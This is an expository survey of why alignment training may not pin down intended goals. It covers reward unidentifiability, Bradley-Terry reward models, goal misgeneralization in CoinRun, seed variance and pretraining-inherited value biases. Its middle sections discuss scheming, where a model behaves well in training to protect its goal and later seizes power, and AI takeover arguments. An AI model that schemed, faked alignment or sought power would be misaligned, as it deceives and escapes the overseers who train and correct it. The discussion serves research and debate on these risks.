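Without assumptions about how a person plans, any reward is compatible with their behavior. For example, every sensible explanation has an opposite in which the person wants the reverse of what we think and pursues it in the reverse way, and both predict the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system acting for the person can't rule out an outcome at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

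More plausible explanations can also fit the same behavior. Suppose the man barred himself from betting sites in January and asks how to get around the block in March. He may want to stop gambling and be asking in a moment of weakness, he may want to gamble and have barred himself in a panic, or he may have changed his mind. Armstrong makes the same point in an essay, using a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch again. The switch is like coercive brain surgery if the machine wants to press the first button, and like a release from tiresome obligations if it wants to press the second. The switch might also change what the machine wants. Even someone who has read the machine's entire program can't tell which description is right.

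A preference for simple explanations may not be enough to recover the reward, although it was enough for Chater and Vitányi's language learner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program can produce the simplest pair that fits the behavior, run it to get $\pi$, and then use $\pi$ to build any of the three pairs above. If these extra steps take $c$ bits, each of the three is at most $c$ bits more complex than the simplest pair. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite also adds few bits, since it takes only two minus signs.

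This result is weaker than it first appears, because a pair can be close to the simplest without being the simplest. Under a prior that halves for every extra bit, a 10-bit difference means odds of 1,024 to 1. If the shortest program that produces a person's behavior computes it from the person's real goals and biases, a preference for simplicity could still pick the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann think this unlikely, because the intended pair would have to contain a lot of information about which choices are mistakes. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair would have to specify the size of each such error. But this argument is informal, and they present its conclusion as a conjecture.

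The opposite of the intended pair is harder to dismiss, since it contains the same information about mistakes with the signs reversed. Any difference in length between the two depends largely on the programming language, and no observation could change the odds between them. This may not apply to neural networks. According to an editor's note to Armstrong's essay, the proof is specific to this measure of complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods engineers use to keep networks from fitting their data too closely.

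### Is it enough to make reasonable assumptions about people?

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the obvious objection that nobody seriously thinks people want the opposite of everything they pursue. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They favor one pairing of planner and reward over another even though both produce the same behavior.

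*Normative assumptions* discusses one candidate, that people are right when they say they regret something. If the man says in April that he wishes he had never got around the block, this assumption favors the explanation that the request was a lapse. Without it, his statement is just more behavior that every fitting pair must also predict. The essay also considers trusting what people say about their values more generally, but points out that people sometimes lie or mislead. *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* guesses that a few assumptions will be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists believe.

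The reply works well against the absurd pairs, which a couple of simple assumptions can exclude. It is less convincing where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of the answers. A learner will try to protect people from such a choice if it assumes the choice is a mistake, or help them make it if it assumes the choice is a preference, and further observations won't correct a wrong assumption.

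A language model can start with such assumptions, because its pretraining text is full of people explaining one another's behavior. It may learn from that text how people usually distinguish what someone did by mistake from what they wanted to do. This makes the absurd explanations much less of a practical worry, but it also means that the answer comes partly from the model's prior rather than entirely from the alignment data.

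There may also be no single reward to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the assumptions that people approximately maximize expected utility, that a utility or reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. It argues that some values are incommensurable and that people construct their preferences instead of consulting ones they already have. If so, a learner that fits a reward to a person's behavior will produce one even when that person hasn't yet decided what they want.

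### What a 73 percent preference reveals

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking people which of two responses is better. Most reward models interpret the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$, it assumes that

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[r(x,A)-r(x,B)]}}.$$

The scale $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose the response with the higher reward. If they prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the scaled difference $\beta[r(x,A)-r(x,B)]$ is about 1. The reward difference could be 1 with $\beta=1$, or 10 with $\beta=0.1$.

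If the scale is the same for all comparisons, this matters little. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the developer can adjust the penalty's strength to suit the scale. But the scale may vary between comparisons. People might choose a correct medical answer over a dangerous one only 73 percent of the time because the error is hard to spot, and choose a polite reply over a slightly curt one 90 percent of the time because the difference is obvious. A reward model fitted with a single scale for both would give courtesy more weight than safety.

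Skalse and colleagues point out that random errors can make comparisons more informative. If people always chose the better response, we could learn only the order of their preferences. We could know that someone prefers A to B and B to C without knowing whether they would give up B for a coin flip between A and C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make more errors when two rewards are closer together, so we can infer the size of the gap from how often they err. But this depends heavily on people making errors in exactly the way the model assumes.

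The reward also has no fixed zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. For example, every response to prompts about mortgages could gain 100 points, and every response to prompts about gambling could lose 100. This does no harm when the model only has to choose between responses to the same prompt, but it could if an agent used the scores to decide which conversations to steer people toward.

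Pooling comparisons from different people raises another problem. A 73 percent preference for A might mean that each person chooses A 73 percent of the time, or that 73 percent of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. The fitted reward difference is about 1 in both cases, but in the second case it would change sign if the developer recruited the two groups in the opposite proportions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled comparisons don't recover a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on whom the developer asked and how the method combines their answers. Direct preference optimization has the same problem.

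Some patterns of preference don't fit any reward. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model can represent only transitive preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73 percent of the time. No reward can rank the three in a cycle. The best fit gives them all the same reward and predicts 50 percent for every pair instead of 73.

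### Responses unlike those compared

Even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, comparisons determine relative rewards only among responses that they connect. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews the conditions. For a fixed set of responses, the rewards are identifiable up to an added constant if a chain leads from any response to any other, with each response in the chain having beaten the next at least once. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the pairs, adding 100 to the rewards of both C and D changes none of the predictions. If A beats B every time, the fit keeps improving as the gap between their rewards grows, so the data put no upper limit on the gap. *ResponseRank*'s own method, which learns how strongly people prefer one response to another, has the same basic limits.

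In practice, almost every response that a reward model scores is new, so it has to rely on features that the response shares with earlier ones. Suppose it scores responses by two features, whether they do what the user asks and whether they are good for the user:

$$r=\theta_1\times\text{asks}+\theta_2\times\text{good}.$$

In the cover letter, mortgage and spreadsheet conversations, the better response has both features and the worse one has neither. If people prefer the better response 73 percent of the time, then with $\beta=1$ we can infer only that $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$. Three pairs of values that satisfy this equation give very different predictions for the man who asks how to get around the block, where complying has only the first feature and declining has only the second.

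| $\theta_1$ ("asks") | $\theta_2$ ("good") | Predicted preference for complying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 27% |
| 5 | −4 | over 99.9% |

More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. A training method that favors small weights would set both to 0.5 and predict 50 percent, though nobody has compared responses in such a case. If people compared responses to the man's request and preferred declining 73 percent of the time, that would add the condition $\theta_1-\theta_2=-1$, and the two conditions together would give $\theta_1=0$ and $\theta_2=1$.

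That solution is unique only because the example allows two features. A real reward model has many more, and it could also learn to treat gambling as a special case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers often build a reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single score. The reward model's initial features therefore come from pretraining, and they affect what it will treat as similar to the man's request.

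## Which goal does a network learn when the training data fit several?

Training always ends with one set of weights, even when many would fit the data. In one experiment with small networks, agents learned the same unintended goal run after run, but in another, a hundred runs on identical data gave varying results.

### The coin at the end of the level

The coin experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still got through the levels competently but generally went past the coin. This happened consistently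 across random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and other chance features of training.

In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A player that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent, so the trained agent probably collected most of its coins only because they lay in its path.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, where the agent keeps its abilities, from capability failures, where it gets stuck or runs into enemies. To make the distinction exact, they compare how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some reward and if it is a "device", a fixed policy with no goal. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable under the reward explanation, while the path of a policy that got stuck was more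 probable under the device explanation. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check, testing agents separately on levels where the intended and suspected goals agree.

The CoinRun agents also learned more than one wrong goal. Their training method has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was there. An actor with the same goal would have stopped at the wall, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

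Another of their experiments shows that whether an agent has learned the wrong goal can depend entirely on what the developer intended. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Although the training reward was correct for both goals, a developer who wanted yellow things would call this a success, and one who wanted lines would call it goal misgeneralization.

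A little variety in the training data had a large effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins in varied positions within the rightmost 20 percent of the level. But the amount of variety a task needs is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, and varied its position within a region near the upper right corner. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though this no longer always worked in training.

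*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation, training may produce an agent that optimizes the unintended goal elsewhere. Whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that use simpler features or provide more frequent rewards. In one of their games, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which required a key. The agents trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests.

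### A hundred runs on the same data

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

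On new examples like those in training, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether each copy had learned grammar or the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The shortcut wrongly treats "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the copies scored between 0.0 and 66.2 percent.

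| Test | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83.6% | 84.8% | about 84% |
| Subject and object swapped, as with the doctor and the lawyer | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" doesn't imply "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

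Guessing would score 50 percent on the last three tests. All the copies failed on passive sentences like the one about the senators, so they shared a strong bias toward the shortcut there. On the other two kinds of sentence, their shared bias was too weak to determine the answer, and chance had a large influence. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training could end at many equally likely sets of weights, so small accidents determined which one the network reached.

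The copies that learned grammar also seem to differ internally from the rest. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the two groups lie in separate basins, regions of low error with higher error between them. Further training on the same kind of examples would therefore probably not turn one kind into the other.

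Researchers have since studied the effect of seeds in newer language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, across five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These runs differ in data order and in all their starting weights, whereas the BERT copies shared almost all their starting weights. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much such runs differ in their next-word predictions. The runs first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did.

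This suggests that chance differences between training runs matter less in large models, at least for ordinary text. But the BERT copies also agreed on ordinary text. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that runs agreed less about rare words than about common ones, so chance may still have considerable influence where data are scarce. Later training stages add more variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed of a fine-tuning run changed benchmark scores by about twice the usual 3.4-point margin of error. Someone who compares two alignment methods by training one model with each could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the method.

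### Why every learner needs a bias

A learner needs some bias to make useful predictions beyond its training data, as a theorem David Wolpert published in 1996 shows. Suppose there are eight kinds of request, and the training data show whether to comply with or decline five of them. There are eight ways to fill in the answers for the other three, and a learner that believes only what the data support has no reason to favor any of them. If it predicts "comply" for all three, it gets all three right in one of the eight cases, two right in three cases, one right in three cases, and none right in the last. On average it gets 1.5 out of 3, the same as flipping a coin, and any other set of predictions has the same average.

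According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible way those cases could turn out. This holds for any number of cases.

But the average gives every possibility equal weight, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. If all eight ways of filling in the answers are equally likely, the five known answers carry no information about the other three, and learning from experience is impossible. In the actual world, similar requests often call for similar responses, and a learner that expects this will do better than one that doesn't. The theorem therefore shows that a learner can succeed only if its bias suits the problem, not that learning from examples is hopeless or that every bias is as good as any other. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the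 theorem for the related point that no single learning method can be the best for every task.

### Do networks prefer simple answers?

Neural networks are useful because their biases suit many problems that people care about. A popular explanation is that they prefer simple functions, and an idealized calculation shows how such a preference could arise without anyone designing it. Suppose a network's weights consist of $N$ bits, and a certain function depends on only $k$ of them. The other $N-k$ bits can take any values without changing what the network does. So $2^{N-k}$ of the $2^N$ possible settings produce this function, which is a share of

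$$\frac{2^{N-k}}{2^N}=2^{-k}.$$

Simpler functions therefore correspond to far more weight settings, so picking weights at random and keeping those that fit the training data would mostly produce simple functions. Chater and Vitányi gave their ideal language learner the same simplicity prior.

Real training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce error, rather than picking them at random. To test how much this matters, Chris Mingard and colleagues (2021) compared how often small networks learned particular functions with estimates of how often random weights that fit the training data would produce the same functions. The two matched closely, which suggests that a good deal of the bias comes from the network's design and much less from gradient descent.

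A network's design can also weaken its preference for simple functions or shift it toward other functions. Teney and colleagues changed only the activation functions, the curves that a network applies to the numbers passing through it. They tuned these curves for particular kinds of data, froze them, and used them to train more than 6,000 new models from scratch. Only 128 numbers carried over from the tuning, yet the new models learned better than standard ones on all seven datasets. Curves tuned for mathematics usually made models worse at language and code. The models were small, with 40 to 120 million parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to these changes. But the result fits the grammar experiments, where a limit on the size of numbers in memory affected which rule a network learned.

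Which goal is "simple" also depends on what the learner can represent easily. The maze agent saw images as colored pixels, which make yellow easier to detect than a diagonal line. An agent that received a list of shapes would probably have found the line easier. Similarly, in Goodman's "grue" example, whether a word is simple to define depends on which words the language treats as basic.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, says that debates about AI often use the word "simple" vaguely, and he separates four meanings. It can refer to the length of a program that does what the network does, or to the number of parameters the network uses to do it. Some people treat simplicity as an objective property that both of these are meant to measure. Others call a hypothesis simple just because it is likely, which makes the claim that simple hypotheses are likely trivially true.

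Carlsmith mostly measures a goal's simplicity by the number of parameters needed to represent it, because a network can use any parameters it saves to earn more reward. Even by this measure, human values may not be at much of a disadvantage. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them to represent concepts like honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. On average, each concept takes up at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. A capable model will need to understand honesty anyway to predict what people do. The only parameters that count against honesty as a goal are the extra ones needed for the model to guide its own choices by that concept, and Carlsmith thinks there may be extremely few of them.

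The same reasoning applies to the assistant. For a network with random weights, "do what is good for the user" is far more complex than "do what the user asks". A model that has already learned both ideas from text might find them about equally easy to adopt. Which goal it adopts would then depend on small differences that nobody has measured.

### Does counting goals predict scheming?

Some people argue that a network is still unlikely to learn the intended goal because so many other goals fit the training data. Carlsmith's report applies this argument to scheming, which he defines as behaving well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose a model understands that it is in training and cares about what happens afterward. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, it may have the same reason to earn high reward now, which is to protect its goal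 from modification. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a much more specific goal. By this reasoning, schemers outnumber non-schemers among the models that do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. If Bob's neighborhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it, and gradient descent might likewise favor one kind of model. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so unless we have reason to think training avoids them all, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

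Both versions assume that scheming would work, which is uncertain. Carlsmith imagines someone who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them better at stacking. They might well end up caring about bricks instead of charity. Katja Grace raised the related problem that if every schemer behaves the same way in training, nothing in training would preserve any particular schemer's goal, so the goal could drift. There are many possible schemers because many different goals could lead to scheming, but that variety would then also make scheming a poor way to protect any one goal.

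Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same kind of counting would prove that neural networks never generalize. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly all the other problems wrong, yet the network generalized to new problems. Other researchers showed that networks can also reach bad solutions, by deliberately producing some that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These often had weights close to those of good networks, but ordinary training still found a network that scored 98.5 percent.

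Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The 2026 essay *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if they pick the line's midpoint at random within the circle. Similarly, asking what share of possible goals is safe makes little sense until someone says how training picks among them.

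Several people who commented on Belrose and Pope's essay accept this criticism but think a revised version of the argument still works. Instead of counting all hypotheses equally, they would weight each one by its simplicity or by the share of parameter settings that produce it. This correctly predicts that networks generalize, because the function for addition is much simpler than one that gives the right answers to 992 problems and arbitrary answers to the rest. They maintain that unintended goals still receive most of the weight.

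Another commenter replies that if simplicity settles the matter, the counting adds nothing to the argument. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips of a biased coin, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. Similarly, a vast number of strange rules would have fit the CoinRun levels where the coin moved, but the agents still learned to pursue the coin.

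The rejoinder is that a CoinRun agent can't scheme. It can earn reward only if its learned goal directly leads it to the coin, so a bias toward simplicity can select from only a limited set of goals. A model capable of scheming can earn reward with almost any goal.

A calculation shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose the intended goal takes $g$ bits to specify, and scheming takes $m$ extra bits for the planning and deception involved. Give each hypothesis of $b$ bits the weight $2^{-b}$, and write $W$ for the combined weight of all the goals that would lead to scheming. Then

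$$\frac{\text{weight of all schemers}}{\text{weight of the intended goal}}=\frac{2^{-m}\,W}{2^{-g}}=W\times 2^{\,g-m}.$$

Since $W$ is a sum of probabilities, it can't exceed 1, however many goals there are. If $W$ is close to 1, the result depends almost entirely on whether the intended goal or the machinery for scheming takes more bits to specify. With $g=20$, the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of scheming if $m=15$, and 1,024 to 1 against it if $m=30$. If the model already represents 10,000 concepts and only has to pick out the right one, $g$ is about 13, and with $m=15$ the odds are about 3 to 1 against scheming. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

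Belrose and Pope think scheming would be hard for a network. They argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it detects a chance to escape. They also think long chains of reasoning would be hard for a network to carry out internally. One commenter answers that any AI powerful enough to be a concern would be good at planning and deception anyway, so $m$ would be small. The commenter grants that deception also takes computing time, because the model has to track both the truth and its cover story, and that this counts somewhat against deception.

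The success of networks at addition doesn't settle this, because a schemer hasn't failed to generalize in the same sense. It pursues the same goal during and after training, and only its circumstances change. Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1 percent or less for scheming that arises spontaneously therefore needs evidence about the disadvantages of scheming in particular. The 2026 essay takes a middle position, that counting provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how training works. In a comment, its author points out that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce one without legs. Evolution made legs common anyway, and nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that makes safe goals common.

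Belrose and Pope also question whether there is any hidden goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact of the matter, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they were likely to meet. On this view, goals are a convenient way to describe behavior. That may be right, but the same training data can still fit agents that behave differently in new situations. An agent that goes right and one that goes for the coin act differently once the coin moves, whether or not either has a goal written in its weights.

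### Do a model's motives have to be human?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader claim, which doesn't require the model to deceive anyone during training. Chapter 4 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*, one question it addresses is why training wouldn't remove "wrong" wants from an AI trained to be helpful. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, restates their argument roughly as follows.

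1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behavior in training.
2. What such an AI most wants is a world that humans would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. If anyone builds a superintelligent AI with current methods, the result will therefore be a world almost without value.

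Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, but humans ended up wanting things like food and love that used to go along with this. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that their book offers extended metaphors where it needs a theory that data could refute. Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have made our ancestors want genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. A language model, however, learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean early on, from text that people wrote, so alignment training can use those concepts. He adds that people who treat a model's bizarre behavior in new situations as evidence for strange drives should also count its good behavior in new situations as evidence against such drives.

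Still, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AIs' motives are alien in important ways, and his main reply is that they could be safe anyway. Small errors in an AI's values could be disastrous if it is going to reshape the world to match them. But developers can instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses chances to seize power, even if it doesn't share our vision of the future. Such an AI needs to reject certain actions, much as an honest person refuses to tell a lie without calculating whether it would reduce the total number of lies.

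Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, argues that an AI's reasons for refusing to seize power could be strange, as long as it refuses on every input it actually meets that gives it an opportunity to go rogue. He compares this to image classifiers, which make odd mistakes on images designed to fool them but are often reliable enough in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that at least one of the AI's many drives will make it want more power. Carlsmith replies that other drives might outweigh this one, such as an aversion to breaking rules or to the consequences of a failed attempt, especially if taking over would be difficult.

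This makes the developer's task easier, because rules that disagree only about situations the AI never meets no longer matter. But developers still need to know how the AI will behave in dangerous situations. They can train and test extensively only on safe inputs, and *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats the step from safe to dangerous inputs as a separate problem, which remains even if the AI isn't faking its good behavior. Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make this step harder, since people can't easily predict how such motives will apply to a new case. An AI pursuing some long-term result might also find a harmful method that its rules don't cover.

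Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well networks already cope with unfamiliar inputs. But a model may be able to correct mistaken skills more easily than mistaken values. If it has learned a wrong formula for the load on a bridge, its results will conflict with other calculations and measurements, so it can find the mistake. If it has learned to value appearing helpful over being helpful, it will meet no such conflict unless it already cares about what its developers meant. Carlsmith still thinks that relying on strange motives to restrain AIs smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous, and that developers who ever have to do so should move away from it quickly.

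## How much does pretraining settle before alignment training begins?

Before alignment training begins, the base model has already learned from trillions of tokens of text. Carlsmith's hope that a model could easily adopt the concept of honesty depends on this earlier learning. But pretraining may also give a model leanings that nobody chose. Researchers have looked for such leanings by training different base models on identical alignment data, and by changing the pretraining data.

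### One-word answers

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, whose scores determine what reinforcement learning encourages. Its method has a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which identifies the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers with certainty. Earlier work applied the method to two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest.

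To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words for agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion, such as "friends" and "family". Ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, scored these words as answers to 27 questions about the best thing and 27 about the worst. The Llama models ranked agency words higher as the best thing than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. A model that simply favored the word "love" would have ranked it high for both, so the reversal suggests that the models differ in what they treat as good. In a second dictionary, of moral terms, words about care showed the same reversal, but words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not.

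The difference is one of degree, since communion words such as love and friendship scored high in both model families. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models.

The underlying language models already showed this leaning. When Christian and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same questions, Llama assigned relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words. This was true of both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so the later training at Google and Meta can't be the whole cause.

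They also worked out which reward would turn one model into the other. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities can therefore serve as a reward that leads from the first model to the second. But a token that neither model would ever produce can still have a huge ratio, so they weighted the result by the token's average probability. With $p$ for the probability under Gemma and $q$ for the probability under Llama, the score is

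$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p).$$

A word with a probability of 2 percent under Gemma and 30 percent under Llama would score 0.43. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion under Llama would score almost zero, even if it were a thousand times less likely under Gemma. Among the roughly 85,000 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

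### The same comparisons for every base model

The ten existing reward models differed in their training as well as their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons, with the same settings and Bradley-Terry objective. One dataset had about 77,000 comparisons, and they drew samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from another.

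With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The two models moved toward each other. Gemma's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while Llama's rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy". Across the runs, more comparisons left a smaller gap, and it took about 100,000 to remove most of it. The choice of dataset made little difference.

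That number doesn't hold for every base model. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B leaned toward communion even more than Gemma did. The gap between Qwen and Llama didn't shrink during training on the 77,000 comparisons, and it remained after training on 106,000. Two reward models that another group built on Gemma and Llama still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

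These experiments cover a narrow range. The controlled runs used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters and measured only agency and communion. We can infer little from one-word answers about how a reward model would score a long reply to someone choosing between a career and a marriage, although the earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. Christian and colleagues also infer that a language model trained on these scores would acquire the same leaning, but they did not test this. The results show that the choice of base model matters, but Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in design and vocabulary as well as training data, so we can't tell which of these differences is responsible.

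### Cakes and cognitive biases

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with a very different test in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025). In one scenario, someone asks a speaker how their cake tasted. The speaker privately gives it one star out of five, and the model has to pick what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gives to being informative, to being kind, and to how the speaker comes across. They did eight training runs, one for each combination of two instruction-tuned base models (Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets and two training methods.

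Training on a preference dataset designed around truthfulness and following instructions increased the weight the models put on information, while training on one that emphasizes harmlessness increased the weight they put on kindness. But the difference between the base models remained, and Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did after training on either dataset. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

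The one exception was the four runs that used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that relies on a reward model. These runs ended up with about the same balance between appearing informative and appearing kind. All four used ArmoRM, one of the six Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues examined, so even the runs that started from Qwen got their feedback from a model derived from Llama.

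In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared how pretraining and instruction data affect a model's cognitive biases. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's. Then they measured 32 biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. Random seeds had a smaller effect. Cognitive biases are errors of judgment rather than values, so this is only indirect evidence about values.

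### Comparisons that say little about values

A leaning may survive 100,000 comparisons because they hardly bear on it, so its survival alone doesn't show that it is strong. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training by asking them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. They recorded whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. Training on two popular preference datasets barely changed the models' stances. In most of the comparisons, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. Like the ambiguous conversations in the assistant example, such comparisons barely favor one value over another, however many there are.

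Bhatia and colleagues then built a dataset in which the two answers in each pair took opposite stances. Direct preference optimization now shifted the models strongly toward a stance they already favored, but only partway toward one they didn't. PPO still had almost no effect, probably because it penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the models' stances changed more. A base model can therefore influence the result both through the reward model built on it and through this penalty.

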